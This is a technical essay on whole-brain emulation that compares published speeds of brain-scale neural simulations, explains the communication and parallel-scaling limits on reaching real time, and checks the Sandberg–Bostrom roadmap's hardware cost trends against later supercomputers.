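Spieler and colleagues left networks of ELM neurons to future work. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) builds such networks and varies the number of memory units per neuron separately from the number of neurons. But its networks have randomly drawn recurrent connections and learn tasks from sensory input, rather than copying a biological circuit. They show that ELM neurons can work together, which is a much weaker requirement than behaving like the cells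 they replace.

Sandberg and Bostrom's proposal to simplify a "gold standard" model step by step could provide a direct test. Researchers could start with a circuit of detailed neurons, such as the Blue Brain Project's model of a cortical column (about 10,000 cells and 100 million synapses), and replace a growing share of the cells with simpler ones. The runs would have to be long enough for learning to change the synapses, because an error too small to notice in half a second could still alter the memories stored in the circuit.

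## Measured speeds of brain-scale simulations

Researchers can predict a brain model's speed on a given machine from operation counts, but timed runs measure its actual speed, including the time processors spend fetching data and exchanging spikes. Researchers have run models with as many neurons as a human brain. All the published speeds are far slower than real time, and none of the models copies a particular person's synapses.

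### The runs in the 2008 roadmap

The largest simulation listed in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap is also the slowest. In 2005 Izhikevich simulated a network of 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses on 27 processors, and one second of activity took 50 days to compute. That is about 4.3 million times slower than real time, though the roadmap gives the figure as 4.2 million. If the work could have been divided perfectly among processors, running the simulation in real time would have required about 117 million of them.

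Models with detailed neurons were also slow, even at much smaller sizes. In 2000 Howell and colleagues simulated 244,000 small cells of the cerebellum and 16 large ones with 4,500 compartments each. Their Cray supercomputer took two and a half hours to compute two seconds of activity, which is 4,500 times slower than real time. In 2006 Djurfeldt and colleagues simulated 22 million six-compartment neurons on an IBM Blue Gene, which ran 5,942 times slower than real time.

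Sandberg and Bostrom divide the Blue Gene's nominal capacity by the number of neurons and get half a million FLOP/s per neuron. The simulation ran almost 6,000 times slower than real time, so by the same measure a real-time run would need about 3 billion FLOP/s per neuron. Six Hodgkin–Huxley compartments need only about 7 million FLOP/s. The synapses, which caused most of the load, and idle capacity must account for the rest.

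Simpler models came much closer to real time. In 2007 Frye and colleagues ran 8 million spiking neurons with learning synapses 10 times slower than real time, partly by packing all the spikes travelling between two nodes (the linked computers that make up a supercomputer) into a single message. Johansson and Lansner's simulation ran 11 times slower than real time, with fewer neurons but 200 billion synapses. They also projected that a Blue Gene could run a macaque-sized cortex in real time, assuming an abstract model of the cortex and a speed that kept growing in proportion to the number of processors.

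### Recent runs

*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022; published in a journal in 2024) describes a model with 86 billion neurons on 14,012 GPUs. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a run with the same number of neurons and about twice as many synapses. In 2025 the Allen Institute announced a much more detailed simulation of a mouse's cortex by Kuriyama and colleagues.

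A group at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany is preparing a model of the human cortex for JUPITER, a European supercomputer. According to Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, the model has 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections.

The table compares these runs with the earlier ones. "Not found" marks an open entry that a fuller account might fill.

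| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Learning | Machine | FLOP/s | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howell, 2000 | 244,000 | not found | 1 or 4,500 compartments | not found | Cray, 128 processors | 7.7 × 10^10 nominal | 4,500 |
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 10^11 | 10^15 | two variables | not found | 27 processors | not found | 4.3 million |
| Djurfeldt, 2006 | 2.2 × 10^7 | 1.1 × 10^10 | six compartments | short-term only | Blue Gene | 1.15 × 10^13 nominal | 5,942 |
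| Frye, 2007 | 8 × 10^6 | 5 × 10^10 | simple spiking | yes | Blue Gene, 4,096 processors | not found | 10 |
| Johansson and Lansner, 2007 | 1.6 × 10^6 | 2 × 10^11 | abstract spiking units | yes | 512 processors | 3.5 × 10^12 peak | 11 |
| Lu and colleagues | 8.6 × 10^10 | 4.78 × 10^13 | integrate-and-fire | none | 14,012 GPUs | 1.5 × 10^17 peak; sustained not found | 65 to 119 |
| Kuriyama, 2025 | 9 × 10^6 | 2.6 × 10^10 | many compartments | not found | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | 7.3 × 10^15 estimated | not found |
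| Jülich group | 2 × 10^10 | 10^14 | spiking | not found | JUPITER | not found | not found |
| Feng and colleagues | 8.6 × 10^10 | 10^14 | integrate-and-fire | none | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | 2.4 × 10^16 sustained | not stated |

The mouse model has 86 connected regions and represents the branches of each neuron and the flow of ions through them. The Allen Institute compares watching the simulation to watching biology in real time, which describes its appearance rather than a measured speed. Feng and colleagues cite the estimate of 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s, about 2 per cent of the peak rate of the nodes used.

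It is unclear whether the group has run the full network on JUPITER or only shown that it could. The technical paper is probably *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025). Its title refers to building a network in memory, a phase that real-time factors exclude. The group's earlier model of one human hemisphere had 3.5 million neurons and 42 billion synapses, according to EBRAINS's *Spiking neural networks reach a new level*.

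### A human-sized network at 65 times real time

Lu and colleagues timed their model at three average firing rates. Simulating one second of activity took 65 seconds at about 7 spikes per neuron per second, 78.8 seconds at 15 and 118.8 seconds at 30. A straight line fitted to these results gives about 46 seconds at zero spikes, so most of the time at the lowest rate went on work that does not depend on spikes. If the same line applies at lower rates, the model would run almost 50 times slower than real time even if its neurons averaged one spike per second.

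Arithmetic took up little of that time. At a generous 100 operations per neuron per millisecond, updating the neurons for one second of biological time takes 8.6 × 10^15 operations, which the GPUs could do in about 0.06 seconds at their theoretical peak. The researchers attribute most of the time to memory access and to sending spikes between GPUs. They placed strongly connected neurons on the same GPU where possible, which cut the heaviest traffic between GPUs by up to half.

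The reported figure of 47.8 trillion synapses probably counts every connection twice, since each connection acts through two types of receptor. Neurons in the model have an average of 1,000 inputs each, or 100 in the cerebellum. With about 17 billion neurons outside the cerebellum and 69 billion inside it, this comes to 23.9 trillion connections, exactly half the reported figure.

*On the path toward brain-scale simulations* (Wang and Aimone, 2024) points out that the run had about a tenth of the brain's synapses and used about a tenth of the FLOP/s of an exascale machine (10^18 FLOP/s). It infers that the largest supercomputers are roughly big enough to model every synapse. But that FLOP/s figure matches the GPUs' theoretical peak, and the run was still at least 65 times slower than real time. Lu and colleagues found that ten times as many synapses per neuron require about nine times as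 much hardware. That would be 126,000 GPUs, and there is no reason to expect them to run the larger simulation any faster.

### CerebroSim

Feng and colleagues wrote CerebroSim for LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen with 22,680 nodes. Their largest run used 18,432 nodes to simulate 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Each synapse has its own delay and strength, but the strengths never change. The researchers left out learning because they thought there was too little biological evidence to set its parameters across a whole brain.

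The whole model fits in the memory of 4,608 nodes, a quarter of the number used in this run. Those nodes have 2.7 petabytes in total, close to the 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes scaled up from the 2025 mouse estimate. The remaining nodes were there for speed. This supports Sandberg and Bostrom's view that speed is a harder problem than memory, at least for a network with a tenth of the synapses they assumed.

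Each node has a theoretical peak of 120.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and the program sustained 24.44 × 10^15 FLOP/s in total. The share of the peak was therefore

24.44 × 10^15 ÷ (18,432 × 120.6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1%

Spike delivery is limited mainly by memory access, because the targets of each spike are scattered through memory and each needs only a little arithmetic once fetched. Messages between processors were also small, averaging 357 bytes, while network links work best with several kilobytes at a time. Feng and colleagues bundled messages heading the same way and used synaptic delays to send some spikes early. These changes made the program 59 to 262 per cent faster than it was with standard communication routines.

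The earlier comparison with El Capitan assumed that programs run at full speed. At 1.1 per cent of the peak, the roadmap's spiking model, at its printed total of 10^18 FLOP/s, would run about 35 times slower than real time instead of faster. At the rate that CerebroSim sustained, it would run about 41 times too slowly:

10^18 ÷ (24.44 × 10^15) ≈ 41

This is only a rough guide, because the roadmap's total assumes that every synapse needs an update at every step, while CerebroSim processes synapses only when spikes arrive. A model with many compartments does more arithmetic on each piece of data, so it might use a larger share of the peak, but it also needs far more operations. At the same sustained rate, a model needing 10^21 FLOP/s would run about 41,000 times slower than real time.

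The speed of CerebroSim is unknown. Feng and colleagues report computing times of 2,867 to 2,930 seconds but do not state how much biological time these runs covered. The real-time factor would be about 2,900 if they covered one second and about 29 if they covered 100 seconds. Calculating it from the sustained FLOP/s would also require the number of operations per second of biological time. The researchers call the run a performance record. That may be true of its size and sustained FLOP/s, but there is no basis for calling it faster than the run by Lu and colleagues.

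The paper shows how well the program uses additional nodes. In a weak-scaling test, which enlarges the model along with the machine, 128 times as many nodes did about 116 times as much work per second, an efficiency of 91 per cent. Including start-up and shutdown lowers this to 77 per cent. In a strong-scaling test, which keeps the model the same size, the whole-brain model ran about 3.8 times faster on four times as many nodes (18,432 instead of 4,608), an efficiency of 94 per cent.

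A model of half the brain ran at 93 per cent efficiency on 9,216 nodes, relative to 2,304 nodes, but at only 71 per cent on 18,432. The last doubling of nodes made it only about 1.5 times faster because each node no longer had enough computation to hide the time spent on communication. The whole-brain model would have equally little work per node on 36,864 nodes, which is more than LineShine has. Its 94 per cent efficiency therefore does not show that a larger machine could run it in real time.

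### Regenerating synapses from a seed

Izhikevich's 27 processors could not have stored 10^15 synapses, so his program generated them as needed. CerebroSim has a similar option, which uses a pseudo-random number generator. The generator turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks random but is always the same for a given seed.

When a neuron fires, the program calculates a seed from the neuron's identity and a few other numbers. It uses the resulting pseudorandom sequence to choose the neuron's targets and the strength and delay of each synapse, delivers the spike, and discards the list of synapses. The program produces the same synapses the next time the neuron fires, so it doesn't need to store them. This suits a machine whose processors spend most of their time waiting for data from memory.

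Feng and colleagues tested the method on 144 nodes with 0.78 per cent of the model's brain regions. A more compact index cut memory use to 65 per cent of the original, and regenerating the synapses cut it to 21.8 per cent. They do not say whether the 86-billion-neuron run used regeneration.

The method suits a model of a typical brain, where any wiring with the right statistics will do. In an emulation, the wiring has to match the scan. A 64-bit seed can produce at most 2^64 different lists of targets for a neuron. The number of ways to choose 10,000 targets from 10^11 neurons is about

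(10^11)^10,000 ÷ 10,000! ≈ 2^247,000

so almost no real list has a seed that produces it. Specifying one takes about 247,000 bits, or 31 kilobytes per neuron and 3.1 petabytes for the brain, before adding the strengths of the synapses. Real wiring follows some rules, such as a preference for nearby cells, and a program could use these to compress the list. It would still have to store whatever makes one person's wiring different from another's.

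Learning causes a similar problem even in a generic model, because the seed reproduces only a synapse's original strength. The program could store just the synapses that have changed, but this saves little memory if most synapses change. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore call Izhikevich's model "rather ill suited for brain emulation". They add that most simulations with randomly drawn parameters stored those parameters anyway, so an emulation with the same structure should not need more memory than those simulations.

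### The cortical microcircuit

Speed comparisons are more reliable when different machines run the same model. Since 2018 the usual choice has been a circuit published by Potjans and Diesmann in 2014, which represents the neurons beneath one square millimetre of cortical surface. *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* (2024) gives the circuit's size as 77,169 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and about 300 million synapses. According to Kurth and colleagues, it is the smallest network that has both a realistic number of synapses per neuron and a realistic one-in-ten chance that two neurons connect.

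At first, one second of activity took several minutes to compute. Senk and colleagues collected the later results, of which these are the main steps:

| Year | Hardware | Real-time factor | Energy per synaptic event (microjoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 20 | 4.4 |
| 2018 | CPUs, 12 nodes | 2.5 | 9.9 |
| 2018 | One Tesla V100 GPU | 1.8 | 0.47 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 1 | 0.60 |
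| 2021 | One Titan RTX GPU | 0.7 | not measured |
| 2022 | CPUs, 2 nodes | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 2022 | IBM INC-3000, 345 FPGAs | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 2023 | One RTX 4090 GPU | 0.27 | 0.074 |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 FPGAs | 0.05 | 0.048 |

SpiNNaker is a neuromorphic computer, a network of many simple, low-power processors whose design follows the way neurons communicate. Its designers intended it to run networks in real time with 1-millisecond steps, but the microcircuit needs 0.1-millisecond steps, so in 2018 researchers had to slow the machine down 20-fold. A year later they divided the processing of spikes among more processors and chose starting voltages that avoided a burst of spikes in the first step. SpiNNaker then ran in real time, completing every step on time in runs lasting 12 hours.

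GPU simulations first ran faster than real time in 2021, and simulations on ordinary processors (CPUs) did so soon afterwards. The fastest full-size simulation ran 20 times faster than real time on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The neuroAIx team designed circuits for updating neurons, fetching synapses and passing messages between chips.

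BrainScaleS, another neuromorphic system, gives each neuron its own analogue circuit instead of calculating its voltage. It runs 10,000 times faster than real time. But its silicon wafer has only 43 million synapses, so researchers shrank the microcircuit and changed its synapse model to make it fit. The table omits the result because these changes made it a different network.

A human brain has between 330,000 and 3.3 million times as many synapses as the microcircuit. About 90,000 to 900,000 RTX 4090 cards could run that many copies of the microcircuit in real time if the cards never had to exchange spikes. At neuroAIx's energy use, simulating 10^15 synapses that are each active once per second would draw 48 megawatts. Connecting the copies would take more cards and more power. Senk and colleagues note that a model of 32 visual areas in the macaque, built from adapted microcircuits, still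 runs much slower than real time.

The microcircuit also helps to explain why the human-sized run was so slow. It produces about 960 million synaptic events per second of biological time, and the V100 processed about 520 million per second of computing time. Each GPU used by Lu and colleagues processed roughly 180 to 370 million per second at the lowest firing rate. These GPUs therefore processed events only somewhat more slowly than the V100, but each had about 80 times as many neurons to simulate. The comparison favours the larger run because it exchanged spikes only every millisecond.

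### What the accuracy checks can detect

A simulation of the microcircuit passes the benchmark if its firing rates, the irregularity of its spikes and the correlations between its neurons match reference data. Senk and colleagues report that the correlations stay the same when every synapse in a group has the group's average strength. A simulator can therefore pass without storing individual strengths, and the INC-3000 system regenerated its synapses during the run. The benchmark is a fair test of speed for this network, but it would not detect the loss of the individual strengths, which hold the memories in an emulation.

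Lu and colleagues compared their model with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans of Jianfeng Feng, one of the researchers. fMRI tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. They adjusted the parameters of a smaller model, with 200 million neurons and 100 synapses per neuron, until the simulated and measured signals had an average correlation of 0.93 at rest. They found that larger networks with the same statistics gave highly consistent signals. If a network with 1/430 of the neurons fits the scans about as well, a good fit cannot show that the full model's 86 billion neurons behave correctly.

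They also had Feng rate pictures and fed activity inferred from his visual cortex into the model. The correlation between the model's activity and his was 0.98 in the region where they had fitted the input but averaged 0.53 across the brain. Ratings predicted from the model's activity had a correlation of 0.575 with his real ones. This is some evidence that the large-scale wiring carries signals to the right regions. These comparisons do not test individual synapses, because the model draws them at random from statistics for each small block of tissue.

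Lu and colleagues found that with time steps of 1 millisecond, membrane voltages after one second differed by about 5 per cent from those calculated with steps a thousandth as long, and the error tended to grow in longer runs. They considered this acceptable because they compared the model with scans taken every 0.8 seconds. For an emulation that has to run for years, researchers would need evidence that such errors do not change its behaviour.

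Feng and colleagues provide less evidence that their simulation is accurate. They plot the spikes of 5,638 neurons under normal and epileptic conditions and describe the epileptic activity as more irregular and clustered. They acknowledge that the output of spiking simulations doesn't match fMRI signals, and hope better models of blood flow will resolve this. Thomas Nowotny, who works on GPU simulation at the University of Sussex, said of the JUPITER project that researchers can build brain-sized simulations but can't simulate the brain itself.

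Neither of the two human-sized runs since 2020 that have published descriptions includes learning, so they cannot show whether timing errors would gradually alter the synapses, as they did in the test by Brette and colleagues. Learning would also slow the simulations down. Senk and colleagues expect it to lengthen run times even for the microcircuit, and they think larger models with learning are beyond the best current simulators.

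## Why adding processors does not always add speed

Each neuron's next state depends only on its current state and the signals that reach it, so a computer can update billions of neurons at once. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore call brain models "naturally suited for parallel simulations". In principle, a project could give each processor a share of the neurons and keep adding processors until the model ran in real time.

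In practice, the processors also have to exchange spikes. A neuron receives spikes from thousands of others, some on the far side of the brain, whereas a patch of air in a weather model mainly affects its neighbours. For the 86-billion-neuron run of CerebroSim, Feng and colleagues divided the model among 294,912 copies of the program, and each copy had to send spikes to an average of about 19,000 others.

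### The time available for one step

Suppose that one processor would need a time W to do all the work of one time step. If n processors share the work equally, each finishes in W/n. They then exchange spikes, which takes a time C. To run in real time, they must do both within Δt, the biological time that the step covers:

W/n + C ≤ Δt

If researchers enlarge the model as they add processors, the total work W grows in proportion to n, and each processor's share stays the same. If they keep the model the same size, each processor's share, W/n, shrinks, but the exchange time C does not, so a step can never take less time than C. This limit applies to emulating a human brain, which requires speeding up a model of fixed size.

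The exchange also takes longer on larger machines. Zenke and Gerstner (2014), in *Limits to high-speed simulations of spiking neural networks using general-purpose computers*, modelled the standard methods for giving every processor the spikes from all the others. In one method, the processors pass data around a ring, which takes n − 1 rounds. Faster methods double the amount of data that each processor holds in every round, and need only log₂ n rounds, rounded up. The run time with the faster methods is

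T = α/n + β⌈log₂ n⌉ + γ(n − 1)/n

Here α is the time one processor would need for the computation, β is the delay in each round, and γ depends on the amount of data. As n grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, the second keeps growing, and the third levels off at γ.

For short messages, β consists mostly of latency, a delay that does not depend on the message's length. On LineShine, the supercomputer that ran CerebroSim, latency is 1.07 microseconds for one network hop, while one of the machine's 200-gigabit links can transmit the run's average message of 357 bytes in about 0.014 microseconds. A faster link would therefore hardly speed up a single message. The amount of data that links can carry per second, which Zanichelli and colleagues list among the main bottlenecks, matters more when many messages compete for the same link.

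A step of 0.1 milliseconds leaves time for

100 ÷ 1.07 ≈ 93 successive hops

if the processors do nothing else. On 18,432 nodes, the ring method would take 18,431 rounds, or about 20 milliseconds at one hop per round, which is 200 times too long. The faster methods would take 15 rounds, or 16 microseconds, and leave 84 microseconds for computation. These are minimum times, because they leave out packing the messages, unpacking them and waiting for busy links.

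The next table applies the same latency to a hypothetical model. A single processor would need one second to compute each 0.1-millisecond step, so it would run the model 10,000 times slower than real time.

| Processors | Computation (microseconds) | Exchange (microseconds) | Total (microseconds) | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10.7 | 1,011 | 10 times slower than real time |
| 10,000 | 100 | 15.0 | 115 | 1.15 times slower |
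| 100,000 | 10 | 18.2 | 28.2 | 3.5 times faster |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 21.4 | 22.4 | 4.5 times faster |
| 10,000,000 | 0.1 | 25.7 | 25.8 | 3.9 times faster |

Going from 100,000 to a million processors makes the model only 26 per cent faster, and going to ten million makes it slower. But the model reaches real time with about 11,800 processors, compared with 10,000 if exchanging messages took no time. Latency alone therefore does not prevent real-time simulation with 0.1-millisecond steps, provided that messages travel without congestion and the processors share the work evenly.

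### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described this limit for programs in general. If a share s of a program's run time cannot be divided among processors, then n processors speed it up by a factor of

1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/n)

If 1 per cent of a program's work cannot be split among processors, 1,000 processors make the program 91 times faster, and no number of processors can make it more than 100 times faster. This limit follows from Amdahl's law, which applies to strong scaling, where the problem stays the same size as processors are added.

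John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with larger machines usually run larger problems. If the indivisible part takes a share s of the time on the parallel machine, that machine does

s + (1 − s) × n

times as much work as one processor could do in the same time. With s at 1 per cent and 1,000 processors, this comes to 990 times as much. Gustafson's law applies to weak scaling, in which the problem grows with the machine. It explains why researchers could reach 86 billion neurons long before they could run them in real time.

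Amdahl's law can also show whether more processors could bring an existing simulation to real time. The fastest human-sized run by Lu and colleagues was 65 times slower than real time. More processors could close that gap only if less than 1/65 of the run time, about 1.5 per cent, was spent on work that they cannot speed up. The true share is probably larger, because sending spikes between GPUs was one of the two main causes of the slowness.

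Real programs follow Amdahl's law only roughly. The law treats the indivisible part of the work as constant, but communication usually grows with the number of processors. Dividing a model more finely can also help, by letting each share fit into a processor's fastest memory, and Sandberg and Bostrom note that some simulations have sped up more than proportionally this way. In the 2006 Blue Gene simulation of 22 million neurons, speed rose in proportion to the number of processors up to 4,096, but at 8,192 there was an overhead of 23 per cent.

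### How synaptic delays help

A spike takes time to travel along an axon and cross a synapse. If the shortest delay between neurons on different processors is d, a spike fired now cannot affect another processor's neurons until d later. Each processor can therefore compute that much biological time on its own before it needs any news from the others. If d covers k steps, the condition for real time becomes

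k × W/n + C ≤ k × Δt = d

The processors now have to exchange spikes within the shortest delay instead of within a single step. With a shortest delay of 1 millisecond and steps of 0.1 milliseconds, they exchange spikes once every ten steps and have time for 934 hops. This shortcut introduces no error, because no spike arrives late.

Zenke and Gerstner varied the delay in a network of 4,000 neurons from 0.2 to 20 milliseconds. With longer delays, the simulation made better use of many processor cores. But they questioned whether delays of 20 milliseconds are realistic, and an emulation would have to use the delays of the brain it copies. The shortest delay in the standard microcircuit benchmark is 0.1 milliseconds, the same as its time step, so the processors have to exchange spikes at every step.

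Unlike chemical synapses, gap junctions have no significant delay, so a simulation must either keep two neurons joined by a gap junction on the same processor or exchange their voltages between processors at every time step.

### Levels with much shorter steps

At level 9 of the roadmap, which tracks where protein complexes are, a time step lasts 1 microsecond. One network hop on LineShine takes longer than that, so two nodes that had to exchange data at every step could not run in real time even if their computations took no time.

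Synaptic delays would help again if each neuron ran on a single node, because only spikes would then cross the network. But the roadmap's estimate for this level is 10^30 FLOP/s, or 10^19 FLOP/s per neuron, nearly four times the theoretical peak of the whole of LineShine. More than 80,000 LineShine nodes would have to share one neuron and exchange data every microsecond about the molecules moving between its parts.

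A level 10 emulation follows single molecules and takes 10^15 steps for each second of brain activity. Each update of a molecule depends on the one before, so separate processors cannot compute successive updates at the same time. A processor with a clock speed of 1 gigahertz completes 10^9 cycles per second. Even if each update took only one cycle, the emulation would run a million times slower than real time. Light travels 0.3 micrometres in the time that one step covers, so a signal could not cross a chip. Adding more of these processors would not bring the emulation to real time unless the method changed.

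### Measurements with and without learning

Zenke and Gerstner tested the limit on up to four ordinary 16-core machines linked by Ethernet. One of their models had 25,000 neurons and 34 million synapses, of which 20 million could change strength depending on the timing of spikes. The synaptic delay was 0.8 milliseconds, so the machines exchanged spikes every 0.8 milliseconds of biological time.

With fixed synapses, the distributed simulation got no faster than about five times real time. With learning, the updates to neurons and to learning synapses each levelled off at about 0.15 seconds of computing per second of biological time. Delivering spikes took longer beyond 24 cores, probably because every process kept its own copy of the recent activity of all the neurons, so adding processes repeated this work instead of dividing it. Another version, which calculated these records only when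 needed, divided some of the work better but was slower overall, so good scaling does not guarantee high speed.

Learning also made the processes finish further apart. Each process handled a different number of spikes by chance, and more spikes meant more synapses to update. On a single machine, the gap between the first and last process to finish was close to zero with fixed synapses but rose to about 0.05 milliseconds with learning. At real time, that is a small part of the 0.8 milliseconds between exchanges. At ten times real time, exchanges would be only 0.08 milliseconds apart, and the gap would take up more than half of that. With several machines, the delay in sending messages mattered more than the wait for the slowest process.

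They concluded that ordinary computers can run models of this size with learning synapses in real time, but that going beyond ten times real time is difficult. They wrote that a much larger speed-up would need special hardware. Newer results with fixed synapses support this. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* describes how researchers at the Jülich Research Centre ran the microcircuit benchmark on processors that the company Graphcore designed for machine learning. Each chip has 1,472 cores with their own fast memory. Four chips ran the model 22.7 times faster than real time, slightly above the 20-fold record on FPGAs.

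Eight chips were slower than four, running at no more than 15.6 times real time. Computing each 0.1-millisecond step took about 4.4 microseconds on four chips and 6.4 on eight, even though each core had half as much to do. The researchers explain that the model needs so little computation that it benefits most from keeping its data close together.

The researchers also found that work is hard to share evenly when each processor has very little of it. Four chips run 35,328 threads, or parallel strands of the program, each delivering an average of 2.7 synaptic events per step. They estimate that the busiest thread handles 5 to 14 times that average, depending on how they group the cores, and the others must wait for it. The W/n in the formula is therefore a best case, and adding processors can make the imbalance worse. Learning synapses would add their own uneven load, as they did in the 2014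 tests, but the microcircuit has none.

### Placing connected neurons together

Many simulators assign neurons one at a time to each processor in turn. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* notes that this balances the load well if the network and its activity are uniform, but ignores the layout of real brains. Putting strongly connected neurons on the same processor, as Lu and colleagues did, reduces the number of spikes that have to travel between processors.

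Grouping neighbouring neurons on the same processor can also allow more time for each exchange between processors. Delays tend to be longer over longer distances, so the connections between processors will mostly have long delays. The shortest delay among them sets the deadline, so the benefit depends on leaving few short connections between processors.

If nearby neurons are grouped on the same processor, the processors handling the most active brain regions would hold up the rest. Grouping also helps only where the wiring has some spatial order. Connections within each population of neurons in the microcircuit are random, so grouping those neurons would do little to reduce communication between processors. A whole brain has more order, but some spikes will always cross between processors, so grouping can raise the limit on speed but not remove it.

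### Hiding communication behind computation

Processors can also compute while messages are on their way. According to Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *OACM*, the MONET simulator exchanges spikes twice per shortest delay. The processors calculate one half of the interval while the spikes from the previous half travel. Each cycle then takes as long as the slower task, instead of the time for both added together. This can at most double the speed, and does so only when computation and communication take equally long.

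CerebroSim sorts messages by urgency. Message delays ranged from 1 to 354 steps and averaged 76, so the program could send most messages well before they were due. Messages due in the next step had to be sent immediately, and they accounted for the small amount of communication time that still added to the run time. With more processors, each has less computation to overlap with communication, so more of the communication time adds to the run time, as in the largest half-brain run.

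OACM, a communication method from the same research group, lets processors run ahead without waiting for every message. The program saves each neuron's state at every step. If a spike arrives late, it returns the affected neuron to an earlier saved state, recalculates the steps since then, and sends corrections for any spikes that have changed. All the processors synchronise only after a fixed number of steps. On up to 174 nodes, OACM ran a model of several areas of a marmoset's brain up to 1.4 times faster than the simulator it was based on.

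Running ahead saves time when late spikes are rare or change little. If one late spike causes another on a different processor, each correction still has to cross the network. The saved states also take up memory. An emulation that controls a body could not take back a movement after a correction arrived, so it would have to delay its output until the result was final.

### Custom and wafer-scale chips

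Latency is much lower within a chip than between computers. *Scalable neuromorphic computing from autonomous spiking dynamics in a clockless reconfigurable chip* (2026) describes a chip without a central clock, in which spikes travel along chains of simple circuits. Its shortest connections have an average delay of 11.2 nanoseconds, about a hundredth of a LineShine hop. But the strengths and delays of its synapses are part of the physical wiring, so synapses that learn would need a different design.

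The drawback of such hardware is the limited memory on each chip. The microcircuit, with 300 million synapses, barely fits in the memory of four Graphcore chips. At the same density, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would need 1.3 to 13 million chips, and spikes would again have to travel long distances between them.

Larger pieces of silicon help, but a human brain would still need at least 2.3 million BrainScaleS wafers, at 43 million synapses per wafer. The wafers are also harder to connect because the system runs 10,000 times faster than real time. At that speed, a synaptic delay of 1 millisecond lasts only 0.1 microseconds, about a tenth of the time a LineShine hop takes. Custom chips can therefore speed up simulations of small networks, but for a whole brain the links between chips would limit the speed.

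### Longer steps and different methods

Longer time steps reduce the computation but do not give messages more time to arrive, because spikes still have to reach their targets within the shortest synaptic delay. They also introduce errors. Zenke and Gerstner compared steps of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.01 milliseconds with a more precise simulation. Firing rates matched at all three, but the irregularity of the spikes differed significantly at 0.4 and 0.1 milliseconds.

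In a simulation of single molecules, a slightly longer time step would make little difference, because the gap is at least a millionfold. A model could instead calculate the chance that two molecules react over a much longer interval, without following each collision. This would remove the limit, because the model would no longer need 10^15 successive updates per second. It would lose the molecules' exact paths, but these probably do not matter, because the brain is noisy.

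## How fast hardware has improved, and its physical limits

If adding processors eventually stops making an emulation faster, its speed will also depend on how fast each processor, its memory and its links become. The roadmap's dates assume that processing per dollar grows tenfold every 3.7 years (the supercomputer trend) or every 6.4 years (the commodity trend). Hardware built since 2008 shows which assumption was closer to the actual rate.

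### The roadmap's trends against the record

In the roadmap's tables, $1 billion buys 10^18 FLOP/s, or one exaflop, in about 2008 on the supercomputer trend and 2023 on the commodity trend. The 2008 date comes from a mistake. In an appendix, Sandberg and Bostrom base the starting price on Roadrunner, an American machine that reached 1.026 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008 and cost about $100 million, but their main table lists 10^15 FLOP/s as affordable that year for $1 million, a hundredth of that price. At Roadrunner's actual price, $1 billion bought about 10^16 FLOP/s in 2008. With a tenfold gain every 3.7 years, the same budget would buy 10^18 FLOP/s in 2015. Every other date in the supercomputer column should also be about seven years later.

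The first machine to pass an exaflop on the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, was Frontier in Tennessee, in June 2022. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reports that China had several unlisted machines of this class, so the first may have come earlier. Zanichelli and colleagues give $600 million as a typical price for an exaflop machine. For that budget, the roadmap's formulas predict an exaflop machine in 2016 on the supercomputer trend, six years before Frontier, and in 2025 on the commodity trend, three years after it.

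A comparison of two machines with known prices also favours the slower trend. El Capitan, a $600 million project in California, reached 1.7 exaflops in November 2024, as reported in Capacity Media's *El Capitan topples Frontier as a new exascale supercomputer leads the Top500*. It delivers about 280 times as many operations per second per dollar as Roadrunner did 16.4 years earlier:

16.4 ÷ log₁₀(280) ≈ 6.7 years per tenfold gain

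Correcting for inflation would shorten this by a few months. If the 3.7-year trend had held over the same period, the gain would have been about 27,000-fold, roughly a hundred times the actual gain.

The fast trend probably failed because it wasn't based on prices. Sandberg and Bostrom derived the rate of tenfold growth every 3.7 years from the total speed of machines on the TOP500 between 1993 and 2008, then applied it to speed per dollar. But total speed also rises when governments buy more processors. Growth in total speed has since slowed too. From Roadrunner to the Chinese machine LineShine, which reached 2.198 exaflops in June 2026, the record speed grew tenfold every 5.4 years.

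The ranking has barely changed recently. In November 2026 the top ten machines were the same as in June, and only 27 of the 500 were new, the fewest ever, according to TOP500 (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that the combined speed of all 500 had risen by 4.4 per cent in six months. This does not mean that chips have stopped improving, because companies building data centres for AI are buying the best ones. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that memory and other components are increasingly hard to obtain. If the shortage raises memory prices for a long time, it would also delay the roadmap's dates for storage.

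### What an exaflop costs

Scientific supercomputers traditionally calculate with 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 decimal digits. AI chips get most of their speed by using numbers of 16 bits or fewer. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), the largest AI machine in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus. It had 200,000 chips, an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion and a theoretical peak of 2 × 10^20 16-bit FLOP/s. The paper puts the supercomputer El Capitan at 22 per cent of that 16-bit speed.

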